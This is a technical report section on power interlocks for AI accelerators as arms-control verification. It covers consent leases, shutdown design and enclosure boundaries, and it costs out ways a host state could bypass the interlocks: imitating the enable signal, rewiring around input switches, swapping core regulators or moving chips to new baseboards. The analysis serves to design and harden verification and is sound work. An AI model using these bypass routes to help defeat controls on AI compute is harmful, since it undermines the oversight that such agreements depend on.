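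The capacitors cannot supply power for long enough to save this memory. Even at 128 gigabytes per second, the rate of its link toward the wider network, an H100 could copy only about 2 of its 80 gigabytes in 15 milliseconds. The host's software has to save its work before the lease ends, so the module should give a warning, perhaps several minutes ahead.

The electrical shutdown might resemble OAM's response to overheating, in which the baseboard cuts the power, stops the clocks and stops driving the accelerator's input signals. Otherwise, current from a live signal wire can leak into the unpowered chip and may damage it. For a planned shutdown, the server would first save its work and put the accelerator into reset. The module would then withdraw HOST_PWRGD, and the power sequencer would turn off the power rails in the proper order.

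The module must not wait for the host to confirm that it has finished, because the host could then keep the accelerator running by never confirming. A safe design gives the warning, allows a fixed time and then cuts the power regardless. Any work the host has not saved by then is lost.

### Standby rails

Withdrawing HOST_PWRGD leaves the accelerator's inputs live, because the baseboard's supplies come up before that signal and can remain on while the module withholds authorization. Any circuit that draws directly from those supplies may still run, so an inspector could find voltage at the connector even when the accelerator cannot compute. An agreement would have to define "off" by a specific measurement, such as zero volts on the core rail, rather than by the absence of all power.

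These supplies can power the module so that it can request consent while the accelerator is off. But OAM provides them only in S0, the state in which the server is fully running. When the server shuts down, a module that relies on them will lose power and need new consent at the next start. A battery or the server's standby supply would avoid this.

Continuous power also matters for security. O'Gara and colleagues warn that powering off a chip could make it easier to tamper with a licensing mechanism. A refusal leaves the host with idle boards and plenty of time to tamper with them. Petrie and Aarne propose a battery to keep an enclosure's tamper sensors working without external power.

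### What does "off" prove?

An open switch on an unaltered board shows that one accelerator is not computing now, but not what it did before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts AI with uranium enrichment, which inspectors can measure, and notes that computations leave no physical trace distinguishing permitted work from prohibited work. After a host finished a forbidden training run, its accelerators would look the same as ones that had been idle all along.

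The switch also gives no information about other boards. While one accelerator is off, its neighbours and the server's ordinary processors may keep running. Even if 100,000 modules all refuse, that shows nothing about accelerators that never had a module. A small undeclared site could do some kinds of training. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. That is as much as 125 B200s draw, not counting cooling or other equipment.

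If a module stops requesting consent, the verifier cannot tell whether the host has idled the accelerator, the module has broken, or the accelerator is running without it. Petrie and Aarne suggest having accelerators frequently send an "all OK" signal and investigating any that miss a scheduled signal. A power module could send a similar signed report with the core rail's measured voltage. To sign it, the module would need its own private key, which the host could try to extract, whereas checking the verifier's consent requires no secret.

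## What does it take to supply power around the module?

A host that wants to run an accelerator without the module's authorization can imitate the module's signal, supply power from another source, or move the accelerator to a baseboard that has no interlock. A limited search found no published test of any of these methods on a power interlock, so estimates of their difficulty are based on engineering inference. The best evidence from related hardware comes from overclockers, who run graphics cards faster than normal, and workshops that repair and rebuild Nvidia hardware.

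### Imitating the signal

If the module controls the accelerator through HOST_PWRGD or a regulator's enable pin, the host can switch the accelerator on by applying the voltage the module would use to that wire, regardless of the module's output. The host doesn't need to replicate anything else, because the regulators, power sequencer and accelerator all still work as designed.

The parts cost very little, and the work takes only ordinary electronics repair skills. An engineer has to identify the right wire once for each board design, and technicians then have to reach it on every board. How long that takes depends mostly on what covers the wire. Sending pulses instead of a steady voltage protects against frozen software but would not help much here, because the host can generate pulses too.

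A commenter on the forum post *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* makes a more general version of this argument. If a separate chip decides whether a GPU may run, it must send a "cleared to run" signal, and the same signal has to work every time, so the host can copy it and send it again. The commenter proposes putting the check inside the GPU, in dozens to thousands of small circuits that block the chip's internal signals. Each circuit would use one-time challenges, as Petrie's scheme does, so a copied answer would not work again.

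The argument is even stronger against a power interlock, because the accelerator doesn't read a message or check anything else, so it will run on any power within its limits.

*SoK*, a survey by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, explains that cryptography protects a connection only when the parts at both ends can run cryptographic protocols. Processors can, but simple logic and ordinary power regulators can't, so better cryptography won't protect them and a designer has to detect tampering instead. According to the survey, attacks on boards are also much cheaper than attacks on chips, because the features an attacker has to alter are a hundred to a million times larger and a board has only tens to thousands of components, while a chip may have more than a billion transistors.

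Harrison and colleagues recommend using cryptography wherever possible, so that an attacker has to attack a chip rather than the board. A power interlock can partly do this. If the regulator authenticates its commands, the host can no longer succeed by imitating the voltage on a wire and has to replace the part that checks them. Doing it fully would require putting the check in the accelerator's own silicon, as Petrie proposes, but the lock would then no longer depend on an external module controlling the power.

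### How far away can another power source be?

If the module controls a switch in the main supply, the host needs to get power to the far side of that switch. How hard this is depends on the voltage there. A path with resistance R that carries a current I loses

P_lost = I²R and V_lost = IR,

and the current needed to deliver a power P at a voltage V is I = P/V. The table compares the two ends of the last conversion for an accelerator that draws 1,000 watts. It assumes, for simplicity, that all of that power goes through the core rail. An input of 54 volts is realistic: ServeTheHome's *Inspur NF5488M5 GPU Baseboard Assembly* describes a server that runs eight Nvidia V100 accelerators from 54 volts.

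| | 54-volt input | 0.8-volt core rail |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 18.5 amperes | 1,250 amperes |
| Resistance of the added path | 10 milliohms | 0.1 milliohms |
| Power lost in the path | 3.4 watts | 156 watts |
| Voltage lost in the path | 0.19 volts (0.3%) | 0.125 volts (16%) |

The path at the core rail has a hundredth of the resistance and still loses about 45 times as much power. The voltage loss is the more serious problem. According to *epower v*, graphics processors usually need their voltage to stay within 5% or better. The fraction of the voltage lost is PR/V², so a 5% limit allows at most

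R = 0.05 × V²/P.

At 54 volts that comes to about 146 milliohms, and at 0.8 volts to 0.032 milliohms, or roughly 4,600 times less.

Two copper wires, each with a cross-section of 4 square millimetres, similar to household wiring, could reach a supply 1.2 metres away with a total resistance of about 10 milliohms. To cover the same distance at 0.8 volts within the 5% limit, each conductor would have to be a solid copper bar about 36 by 36 millimetres in cross-section. The pair would weigh about 27 kilograms per accelerator, before allowing for the resistance of the joints.

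A regulator with remote sensing can correct for part of this. It measures the voltage at the chip and raises its own output to make up for the loss along the way. But the conductors still waste the same power as heat, and the correction comes too late for fast changes. When an accelerator starts a heavy calculation, its current can jump very quickly, and every conductor has some inductance, which opposes a change in current. The voltage lost to inductance is

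V_L = L × (change in current / time taken).

As an illustration, if the supply path had an inductance of just 1 nanohenry, a jump of 500 amperes in a microsecond would cut the chip's 0.8-volt supply by 0.5 volts. Capacitors beside the chip supply current for the first moments of such a jump, and wide flat conductors have less inductance than wires, but both work best over very short distances. According to *epower v*, even 200 amperes can't practically travel more than a few centimetres.

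An interlock at the 54-volt input is therefore much easier to bypass than one at the core regulator. The host can bypass a switch at the input with an ordinary cable from a supply elsewhere in the rack. The accelerator's own regulators still handle the fast changes, so the new supply only has to provide a steady voltage and tolerate brief surges. This takes more care than imitating a signal, since a mistake can start a fire or destroy the board, but it's familiar work for anyone who builds server power systems. To replace the core regulator, the host has to fit new hardware right beside the chip, where the board's designer has probably left no space.

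### What must a replacement regulator match?

Overclockers have been replacing core regulators for years. EVGA (2017) announced the EPOWER V, a separate regulator board for giving a graphics card more power than its own regulator could supply. EVGA rated the board's main output at 600 amperes and its second at 80. *epower v* gives its price as $250, and TechPowerUp's *EVGA Offers Overclockers the $100 EPower Board* covers an earlier model. Other makers tried the idea too. KitGuru's *ASUSTeK preps external VRM device for extreme overclocking of graphics cards* reports on an experimental ASUS board for up to 500 amperes, and TechPowerUp describes another board, which overclockers have to solder onto the card by hand.

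These products show that a graphics chip will run on a regulator its board's designer never planned for, without any approval step. They're much weaker evidence that a host could convert a fleet of accelerators. The 600 amperes from one of EVGA's boards is only 480 watts at 0.8 volts, so even two boards would fall just short of 1,000 watts. The boards run on 12 volts instead of 54, and each is about as large as a small graphics card. Overclockers also use them on one card at a time for short record attempts, often with liquid nitrogen cooling, whereas an accelerator in a data centre has to run for months.

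Distance from the regulator is a problem even in this setting. *Elmor Labs AMPLE first look* measured the voltage at several distances from another external regulator, and calls the drop under load the "enemy" of such modifications.

Zhou (2021), in *Product Specification*, describes a smaller regulator module from Flex that converts 48 volts directly to 1 volt. Each unit supplies 70 amperes and covers about 28 by 12 millimetres, and up to six can work together. An accelerator that needed 1,250 amperes would need 18 units in three groups, assuming the groups could share the load. They would cover about 60 square centimetres, or a third of the area of an OAM board. A host could perhaps find that space by removing the original regulator or by stacking a second board on top, though the second board and the heatsink would need the same space.

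The host has to remove or at least disconnect the original regulator in any case. A commenter on TechPowerUp's forum explains that if two sources feed the same rail, a small voltage difference drives a large current from one into the other. With 0.1 milliohms between them, a 0.01-volt difference would drive 100 amperes. The host therefore has to alter the board permanently, which also affects whether an inspector would notice.

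The new regulator then has to fit in with the rest of the accelerator in several ways:

- **Voltage control.** Modern processors continually request a higher or lower voltage as their speed changes. EVGA's boards hold whatever voltage the user sets, which suits a record attempt. An accelerator on a fixed voltage would need one high enough for its heaviest load, and would waste power and run hotter the rest of the time.
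- **Other rails.** The memory and the high-speed links have their own supplies. If the interlock controls those as well, the host has to replace them too, though they carry less current.
- **Sequencing.** The replacement has to start at the right point in the order the chip needs. It also has to report that its output is good. On the graphics card that *epower v* describes, the processor stays in reset until it receives that report.
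- **Telemetry.** The accelerator's firmware may expect readings of current and temperature over PMBus, and may slow down or stop if they are missing or implausible.

A host could meet all of these requirements with ordinary engineering, but it would need several accelerators to practise on and a team that understands fast power electronics. A designer could most easily make the job harder by securing the telemetry. If the regulator signed its readings with a secret key, and the accelerator would not start without a valid signature, a replacement could not simply imitate the original. But this requires a change to the accelerator's firmware or silicon. The accelerator would then be enforcing the rule, and a host would look for ways to alter the firmware.

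### Interchangeable regulators

The host might not have to replace most of the core regulator, so replacing it may be easier than the difficulty of fitting a 1,250-ampere supply beside the chip suggests. The bulky power stages, coils and capacitors only carry the current. In a regulator that authenticates its commands, the controller, a separate chip a few millimetres across, would do the checking. If the host could install a controller that doesn't check, the original power stages would still work where they are.

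Nvidia has spent years making such controllers interchangeable to reduce cost and the risk of a shortage. NVIDIA's *OpenVReg* sets out a standard package, pin layout and basic function for voltage regulators and their controllers, so that parts from different makers fit the same place on a board. Several companies sell compatible parts. PowerPulse's *Digital Multi-Phase PWM Non-Linear Controller with NVIDIA Open VReg Compatibility* describes a controller from Monolithic Power Systems that can direct up to ten power stages. According to How2Power's *Multiphase PWM Controller For AI Server And Graphic Cards Is OVR4-22-Compliant* (2025), Alpha and Omega Semiconductor makes one for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200.

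They are also cheap. *Versatile 16-Phase, 2-Rail PMIC Supports NVIDIA GPU-Based Apps* (Goldberg, 2025) covers another Alpha and Omega controller, which follows Nvidia's specification for 16 phases. It costs $4.00 when bought in thousands and has a lead time of 12 to 16 weeks. Ten thousand would cost about $40,000, less than a single accelerator.

Even at that price, the replacement isn't easy, because someone has to configure a controller for the exact power stages, coils and capacitors on the board, and a wrong setting can destroy the chip. These pages also don't show that the B200's board uses a standard controller throughout. The designer of an interlock doesn't have to follow OpenVReg, either. A regulator made for a treaty could use a non-standard pin layout, or combine the check with the power stages so that the host would have to replace all of them together. That would make the bypass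 more expensive, but it would also make the accelerators' maker dependent on one source for the regulator, a risk OpenVReg is meant to avoid.

### Moving the accelerator to another baseboard

If the interlock is on the baseboard, a server technician working very carefully with ordinary tools could move the accelerator to a baseboard without an interlock. Getting that baseboard would be harder than moving the accelerator.

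Small workshops and hobbyists have done this with older Nvidia accelerators. The V100, launched in 2017, came in a version that plugs into a server socket called SXM2. Nvidia has never published the socket's pin layout, but Benchoff (2025), in *Reverse Engineering the Nvidia SXM2 Socket*, worked it out by buying an unofficial adapter card and testing its connections with a multimeter. The adapter lets an SXM2 accelerator work in an ordinary computer, even though the adapter leaves the computer's management bus unconnected. Hackaday's *Getting A Proprietary-Bus GPU Onto PCIe Enables Cheaper Local LLMs, For Now* reports that a video maker bought a V100 for about $100 and an adapter for another $100. According to Tom's Hardware's *$200 Nvidia server AI GPU hacked into a PCIe card with custom PCB*, the result performed quite well.

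The evidence for newer accelerators is weaker. In *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA's Top H100 AI GPUs*, Zuhair describes an H100 adapter that someone in China listed for about $16. Its connectors could supply about 525 watts, but the server version of the H100 can draw up to 700 watts. Zuhair notes that nobody had tested the adapter.

Each of these adapters holds a single accelerator, and the SXM2 adapter has no connector for NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between accelerators. Without NVLink, an H100 has to communicate with other accelerators over a link with about a seventh of the bandwidth. This would slow down the training of large models, in which accelerators constantly exchange results, but would matter little for running a model that fits on one accelerator.

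A host that wanted to train large models would need complete baseboards that each hold several accelerators. *SXM (socket)*, an encyclopedia article, says that most server makers use Nvidia's ready-made HGX boards, which hold four or eight. If ordinary HGX boards were in service before the agreement, the host could have kept some back, and these would need no design work. Otherwise it would have to build its own. The Open Compute Project's *HGX Form Factor R1 Specification* (2022) describes the general form of the board, but falls far short of a full design. HGX boards may also carry Nvidia's switch chips for NVLink, which the host might have to salvage from the interlocked boards. OAM accelerators would probably be easier to move because they share a format.

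An interlock on the accelerator's own board would defeat this kind of move. The host's remaining option at board level would be to remove the chip and solder it to a new board. Workshops in China already do this with gaming graphics cards. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB to 48GB AI card* describes a kit that includes a nearly complete new board, to which a technician transfers the graphics chip and memory. The card's firmware checks the chip's identity, and the technician got past this check with leaked, modified firmware.

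The same kind of work can be automated. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards into AI accelerators* describes a video of a factory where robotic arms and automated soldering equipment move chips from gaming cards to boards suited to servers. The video doesn't show how many chips survive. Moving data-centre accelerators would be harder, because their packages are larger and also contain the memory, and their boards have many more high-speed connections. Even if editing the circuits inside thousands of chips is economically implausible, as Ansari suggests, the factory is direct evidence against assuming the same about boards, since moving thousands of chips to new ones is apparently already a business.

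### What would it cost to bypass 10,000 interlocks?

The cost has a fixed part, for working out a method, and a part that grows with the number of accelerators:

C = D + N × (p + w + yA).

Here, D is the design effort, including any accelerators ruined during design, and N is the number of accelerators. For each accelerator, p is the price of the parts and w is the cost of labour and testing. y is the share of accelerators that the work destroys, and A is the value of one accelerator.

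BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, provides two of these figures. A server with eight B200s cost more than 3 million yuan in China in July 2025, or about $418,000 at the report's exchange rate. A is therefore about $52,000, including each accelerator's share of the server, and 10,000 accelerators are worth about $520 million. One repair firm charged $1,400 to $2,800 to fix an Nvidia accelerator. The upper price is a reasonable stand-in for the labour and testing needed to replace a regulator, since repairs also include diagnosing boards and replacing broken parts.

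The other inputs are assumptions. An engineer costs $200,000 a year and a technician $50 an hour. Imitating a signal or running a cable around an input switch takes one hour, and moving an accelerator takes two. The parts for a replacement regulator cost $500, the price of two EVGA boards. A new baseboard costs $16,000, or $2,000 for each of its eight accelerators. None of the estimates includes a tamper-resistant enclosure.

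| | Imitate the signal or rewire the input | Replace the core regulator | Change the baseboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering effort | 5 person-years, $1 million | 30 person-years, $6 million | 30 person-years, $6 million |
| Accelerators ruined in development | 10, $0.5 million | 50, $2.6 million | 10, $0.5 million |
| Parts per accelerator | $50 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Labour and testing per accelerator | $50 | $2,800 | $100 |
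| Share ruined during the work | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Total for 10,000 | About $3 million | About $52 million | About $29 million |
| Share of the accelerators' price | 0.6% | 10% | 5.5% |

The totals are rough, and some inputs could easily be several times too high or too low. The baseboard price is especially uncertain. If it were $10,000 per accelerator instead of $2,000, changing baseboards would cost about $109 million, or 21% of the accelerators' price. A second repair firm in the Reuters report charges about 10% of a chip's original price, which might be $5,200 for a B200. That figure would raise the cost of replacing regulators to about $76 million.

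Even so, each bypass costs much less than the accelerators it would free. Their price probably understates what a host would pay for a bypass. If the agreement also restricts the sale of new accelerators, the host can't buy replacements at any price.

The total cost depends more on the share of accelerators ruined than on the price of parts. If replacing the regulator destroyed 10% of the accelerators instead of 2%, the total would rise from $52 million to $94 million. For the bypass to cost half as much as the accelerators, it would have to destroy about 42% of them. Customers pay repair shops to work on their expensive chips, which suggests that the loss rate on ordinary boards is far lower. A designer who wants the cost to deter a state therefore has to ensure that failed attempts often destroy the accelerator.

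Time may be a more useful barrier than money. If each accelerator took an hour, 100 technicians could imitate the signal on 10,000 of them in two and a half 40-hour weeks. Moving the accelerators to new baseboards would take the same people five weeks, once they had the baseboards. The repair trade gives a rough idea of how quickly regulators could be replaced. BNN Bloomberg reports that about a dozen firms in China repair Nvidia AI chips, with one repairing up to 500 a month and another up to 200. If all twelve worked at rates between those two, they could process 10,000 in roughly two to four months. Many of their repairs are simpler than replacing a regulator, but a state could hire and train many more people.

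These times leave out the design work and the wait for parts, which could add a year or more for a host starting from nothing. But a host that planned to leave the agreement could prepare beforehand by developing the method on a few accelerators in secret, ordering controllers or baseboards, and training its technicians on scrap boards. Other states would then have only the installation time to react. Installation could take weeks for an interlock that relies on an exposed wire, and perhaps months for one built into the core regulator.

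## Would a regulator inside the chip package resist replacement?

Replacing the core regulator is the most expensive way around an interlock in the estimates above. It would be harder still if the regulator were inside the accelerator's package, the assembly that joins the computing chip and its memory to the board. Chipmakers are already moving regulators into packages to save power. This helps a verifier only if something inside the package checks for consent before the regulator starts. Without that check, moving the regulator could make an interlock easier to bypass.

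### Why regulators are moving closer to the chip

A board regulator switches fairly slowly, so it needs large coils and capacitors. An integrated voltage regulator switches much faster, so its coils and capacitors can be small enough to fit inside the package or on the chip.

Chipmakers want regulators inside the package because power is lost between the regulator and the chip. *Driving Power Delivery Innovations for the AI Data Center Era* (Radhakrishnan, Javvaji and Butzen, 2026), a white paper from Intel's contract-manufacturing business, estimates that a 1-kilowatt accelerator with regulators on the board draws 1,252 watts. The regulators lose 163 watts and the path to the chip loses 89. Of the 1,000 watts that reach the chip, 174 do no useful work because designers set the voltage higher than the chip needs, to allow for sudden dips. At 5 kilowatts, the path loses 2,222 watts, about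 25 times as much for five times the current, and the share of power that does useful work falls from 66% to 42%.

Moving the last voltage conversion next to the chip shortens the path that carries the largest current. Marvell, which designs custom AI chips for cloud companies, claims that its package-integrated regulators can cut transmission losses by up to 85% (Marvell, 2025).

Intel has shipped processors with regulators on the chip for over a decade, and its recent Xeon server processors use a newer version. For AI accelerators, the evidence of adoption so far is mostly announcements. Marvell began offering its regulators to custom-chip customers in June 2025. Electronic Design's *Integrated Voltage Regulators Help Pull Heat Out of Processors* reports that the range will include Empower Semiconductor parts that can go under, beside or inside the package. Ferric has launched the Fe1766,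 which supplies 160 amperes from 35.5 square millimetres of silicon. How2Power's *IVR Delivers 4.5 A/mm2 In Chip-Scale Module* (2026) describes it as a 16-phase converter with built-in coils. TSMC, which manufactures most leading AI chips, called integrated regulators an important technology at its 2026 forum in Taiwan, according to *AI、高速運算系統整合技術躍上檯面 台積挺 iVR 愛普、精材衝* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

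None of these announcements names an accelerator already in service with a regulator in its package, and Intel's timeline puts packaged regulators in the late 2020s. One difficulty is heat. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Voltage Regulation Moves Into The Package*, an Empower manager points out that a regulator handling 1 kilowatt at 90% efficiency gives off 100 watts. He adds that keeping the regulator on the board is simplest where possible. A verifier therefore can't assume that every future accelerator will have a regulator in its package.

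### What would the host have to open?

Protection against replacement depends on where the regulator sits. The positions in the table come from Semiconductor Engineering and Intel's white paper, but the access needed to replace a regulator at each position is an engineering inference.

| Position of the regulator | What the host would have to do to replace it |
|---|---|
| On the board, beside the package | Ordinary board repair |
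| On the back of the board, under the package | Board repair in a tighter space |
| On the underside of the package | Take the package off the board, then replace the regulator |
| On or inside the package's substrate | Open the package and work around the computing chip and memory |
| On the computing chip | Alter the silicon, or feed the low-voltage rail from inside the package |

A regulator on the underside of the package would be fairly vulnerable to replacement. Workshops in China already move graphics chips between boards, and removing the package from its board would expose the regulator. If the regulator were a standard part, the host might be able to buy a version that didn't check for consent.

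A regulator inside the substrate or on the chip is much harder to replace or bypass. Replacing it could easily destroy the computing chip, so losses would probably be far above the 2% assumed for a board regulator. Supplying the core rail from outside would also be difficult. If the package's contacts carry only the higher input voltage, the board has no contact for delivering 1,250 amperes at 0.8 volts.

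However, the host can skip this work if the regulator starts whenever it receives power. The package would then accept power from any source within its limits, and the verification module would control only the board's supply to the package. That supply is easier to replace than a core regulator because its voltage is higher. Intel's regulator chiplet, a small separate chip that fits inside the package, takes in up to 2.4 volts. With the 5% limit on voltage loss used earlier, the supply path for a 1,000-watt accelerator could have a resistance of up to 0.29 milliohms at 2.4 volts, nine times the limit at 0.8 volts. At 12 volts it could have up to 7.2 milliohms, 225 times the limit at 0.8 volts. As with a cable around an input switch, the host's supply would not have to handle the fastest changes in current. An enable pin on the package would not prevent this, because the host could imitate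 its signal.

Compact regulators could help a host bypass interlocks on today's boards. Replacing a 1,250-ampere core regulator with the Flex modules described earlier would take up about 60 square centimetres. Eight Fe1766s could supply the same current from 2.8 square centimetres of silicon. The host would still have to mount and cool them and supply their input voltage, but limited space beside the chip would be less of an obstacle.

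### A consent check inside the package

A limited search found no published design for a consent check on an in-package regulator. The following outline is inferred from Petrie's security blocks, small circuits that each check a signed licence before they let part of a chip work. When the board applies input power, only a small auxiliary supply inside the package starts. It powers a checking circuit, which issues a challenge and waits for a signed lease, much as the external module does in the consent cycle above. The checking circuit starts the core regulator only if the signature is valid, and stops it when the lease runs out.

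The signature could come from the module or from the verifier. A module that signs its own messages can answer a new challenge every few seconds, so the accelerator stops soon after someone unplugs the module. But the module then has to store a secret key in the host's building, and a host that extracted the key could answer the challenges itself. Giving each module a different key would limit the damage to one accelerator, if each package accepted only its own module.

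If the verifier does the signing, the host holds no secret that could be extracted. The module then only relays messages, which the server could do just as well, and the package controls whether the chip can run.

The checking circuit can be small. It needs the compact signature check mentioned earlier and a random number generator, which can take as few as 70 transistors in a design that Petrie cites. The chipmaker can build the public key into the chip's wiring, so nobody can set it wrongly after manufacture.

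The surrounding work is harder to estimate. The chipmaker would have to provide the auxiliary supply and a clock that the host can't slow, and ensure that no factory test mode starts the regulator without a licence. It should also put the checking circuit on the same piece of silicon as the regulator's switches. Otherwise the approval would cross the package as a voltage on a wire, and a host that opened the package could imitate it. Intel's first integrated regulators had their switches and controller on the processor chip, and that layout would keep the approval signal inside the silicon.

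Even with all this, a single circuit would decide whether the accelerator runs. The host controls the power supply, so it might try to make the circuit fail through voltage glitching, which means briefly disturbing the supply to cause logic errors. A state could afford to ruin many accelerators while looking for a reliable method.

### Blocking computation instead of power

Petrie's September 2025 design puts the checks in the computing logic. The chip receives full power, but thousands of security blocks each perform a small, essential task, such as adding numbers or directing data, and stop working when their licence runs out. Another power supply doesn't help the host get around the checks, because the chip already has power. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion. Petrie estimates that they would take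 up about 0.5% of the die.

An attacker needs only one successful alteration to get past a single power switch. With the blocks, Petrie expects that the attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them. If each alteration succeeds independently with probability s, and any failure ruins the chip, the chance of completing k of them is sᵏ. At a success rate of 99.9%, an attacker would almost always get past one switch but would complete 5,000 alterations on only about 0.7% of chips.

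The blocks would also be harder to glitch, because a disturbance would have to cause the right error in thousands of separate circuits. Petrie suggests varying the timing of their checks so that one pulse can't disrupt them all. Designers could place each block's security transistors beside the logic it controls, so that trying to cut out the check might break the logic too.

Chipmakers could distribute power switches over the chip as well. *ReGate* (Xue and Huang, 2025) proposes this for Google's TPUs and similar AI chips to save energy. A transistor between the supply and each part of the chip disconnects that part while it is idle. The circuitry adds less than 3.3% to the chip's area, and in simulations it cut energy use by 15.5% on average. A chipmaker might therefore add such switches for the energy savings alone. But if one approval signal controls them all, a host that forges the signal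 can turn on the whole chip, so for security the checks have to be distributed too.

Distribution helps less against a weakness that every block shares, such as a flaw in the licence check or a stolen signing key. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several block designs and using different keys for different batches of chips. The host might also rewrite its workload to use only parts of the chip that no block controls, so auditors would have to examine the layout for gaps.

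Nobody has published tests of a chip that implements Petrie's proposal. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers add defences against glitching and against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a circuit's power use or timing. The side-channel concern is weaker for Petrie's main design, whose blocks store no secrets. Even if each block needed three times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5% of the H100's total, so space looks manageable. It is less clear whether designers could fit thousands of blocks into tightly timed circuits without causing faults in legitimate use, and finding out would require a working chip.

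A chipmaker willing to change the computing chip would probably do better to control the chip's logic than its power. A check in the regulator makes more sense when the regulator is a separate chip from another supplier, because that supplier could add the check without waiting for a new computing chip.

### Trusting the chipmaker

A separate module has the advantage that both sides can audit it. If the check is inside the package, the module can keep the chip off only if the chipmaker built the check honestly. A distrustful verifier would worry about a hidden way to start the accelerator without consent, especially if the chipmaker were in the host's country. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because a backdoor added in design, manufacture or packaging could affect an entire production run.

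Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that deep integration makes outside audits harder. They suggest confining the checks to dedicated blocks whose design the maker publishes. Integration does make one kind of cheating harder, because nobody can set chips aside before the check is added if it is part of the computing chip. A separate regulator chip wouldn't have that advantage, since someone could swap it during packaging.

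Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If a fraction f of the chips contains an alteration, a sample of n finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If someone had altered 10,000 chips in a run of a million, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including one, though the imaging would still have to reveal the alteration. At the B200's price of about $52,000, the destroyed chips would cost around $16 million, which is affordable for a treaty between major powers. Sampling would not reveal a weakness in the design the auditors had approved, because every chip would match that design.

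### How long before changed chips matter?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that the changeover to new hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. They expect the hardware to take 1 to 4 years to enter all leading accelerator designs, though they call this a rough estimate, and Nvidia doesn't publish its design timelines. Older accelerators would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development, according to an analysis of Nvidia's installed chips by the research institute Epoch AI. If manufacturers began work in early 2027, the changeover would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate for on-chip mechanisms: 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years of deployment.

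Moving to in-package regulators might shorten the first part, since a chipmaker already redesigning its package could add a consent check at the same time. But an arms-control agreement could lengthen the second part. Older accelerators lose importance because newer ones add so much computing power, and Petrie and Aarne note that this would take longer if that growth slowed. A limit on new production would slow it. The older accelerators would still work without a check in their packages, and a host with enough of them could still train capable models. An agreement that took effect in the next few years would therefore have to secure regulators on ordinary boards, within reach of the host's tools.

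## What enclosure would make a power interlock hold?

The cost estimates above all assume an open board, and the cheapest bypass would cost about 0.6% of the accelerators' price. An interlock that can be bypassed for so little has to rely mostly on its enclosure for security.

### Where does the boundary have to run?

To decide what the enclosure must contain, a designer can assume that the host controls everything outside it, including every wire, pipe and connector at the point where it enters the wall. If the host could then start the accelerator without consent, the enclosure leaves out something it needs to contain. This rule is an engineering inference from the bypasses already described.

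If the module controls a switch in the 54-volt supply, the enclosure has to contain that switch and everything between it and the chip, including the power sequencer and the last regulator. Otherwise the host could bypass the switch by connecting an ordinary power supply after it. If the module works by withholding an enable signal, the wire that carries the signal has to be inside too, because the host can imitate the signal anywhere it can reach the wire. Any switches on an OAM accelerator's two small auxiliary supplies also have to be inside.

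The module can sit inside or outside the enclosure. If it is inside, it receives signed messages from the verifier, and the host gains nothing by controlling the cable that carries them. If it is outside, it needs an authenticated link to a small circuit inside, which checks each single-use message and then drives the switch. Sending a plain "on" voltage through the wall instead would make the enclosure pointless. A module that serves several accelerators could share one enclosure with them, an arrangement that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* allows for flexHEG's own processor.

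The choice of switching point sets a minimum size for the enclosure. If the module acts on HOST_PWRGD through a gate on the baseboard, the enclosure has to contain the baseboard, and usually all eight accelerators on it. A switch on the accelerator's own board allows an enclosure around that board alone. (A chip with a consent check inside its package has a smaller boundary still, but accelerators now in service don't have one.)

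Another reason the accelerator must be inside the enclosure is that a host needs only the accelerator to survive a break-in. The host can wreck the enclosure, the module and the baseboard, then run the unmodified accelerator on another compatible board. The enclosure must therefore make it impossible to remove a working accelerator, or ensure that removal leaves evidence or destroys the accelerator. Making removal impossible is probably unrealistic. Petrie and Aarne think states can likely compromise the best enclosures available now, though they find the cost per device difficult to estimate.

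### Board, server, rack or room

Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries of every size from a single chip to a whole data centre. The table applies four of them to 10,000 accelerators. The server and rack sizes come from Supermicro's *Secure AI*, which lists eight accelerators in an HGX B300 server and 72 in a liquid-cooled GB300 NVL72 rack. The other entries are engineering inferences.

| Boundary | Enclosures needed | If an accelerator fails | What has to pass through the wall |
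|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator's board | 10,000 | Open or scrap one enclosure | Power, air or coolant, and all the high-speed signals to the baseboard |
| Server with eight accelerators | 1,250 | Open the enclosure or carry on with seven | Power, air or coolant, network cables |
| Rack with 72 accelerators | 139 | Open the enclosure or carry on with 71 | Power, coolant, network cables |
| Room | One or a few | Technicians go in under supervision | Power, cooling, network cables, people and spare parts |

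Repairs are the main argument against sealing large groups. If a fraction q of accelerators fails each year, the chance that an enclosure with n of them has at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If, for example, each board had a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one board failing would be 34% for a server and 98% for a rack. Fans, pumps, memory and power supplies fail too, so the real chances of a failure would be higher.

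Operators could install spare accelerators at the start and leave the enclosure shut when some fail. At the same failure rate, a rack would need to start with 84 accelerators to have about 72 still working after three years. Petrie and Aarne expect this approach to be easier in a rack like the NVL72, where accelerators communicate through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where a failed chip leaves a gap in a grid that traffic has to go around.

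Engineers could design and install larger enclosures sooner, because a box with the standard dimensions of a tray or rack doesn't have to fit closely around one model of accelerator. But a larger surface has more places for a flaw, and once the host gets in, it has access to everything inside. A host with 10,000 separately enclosed boards has to break in 10,000 times. If the boards are instead protected by one enclosed room, it has to break in only once, and each bypass after that takes no more work than on an open board.

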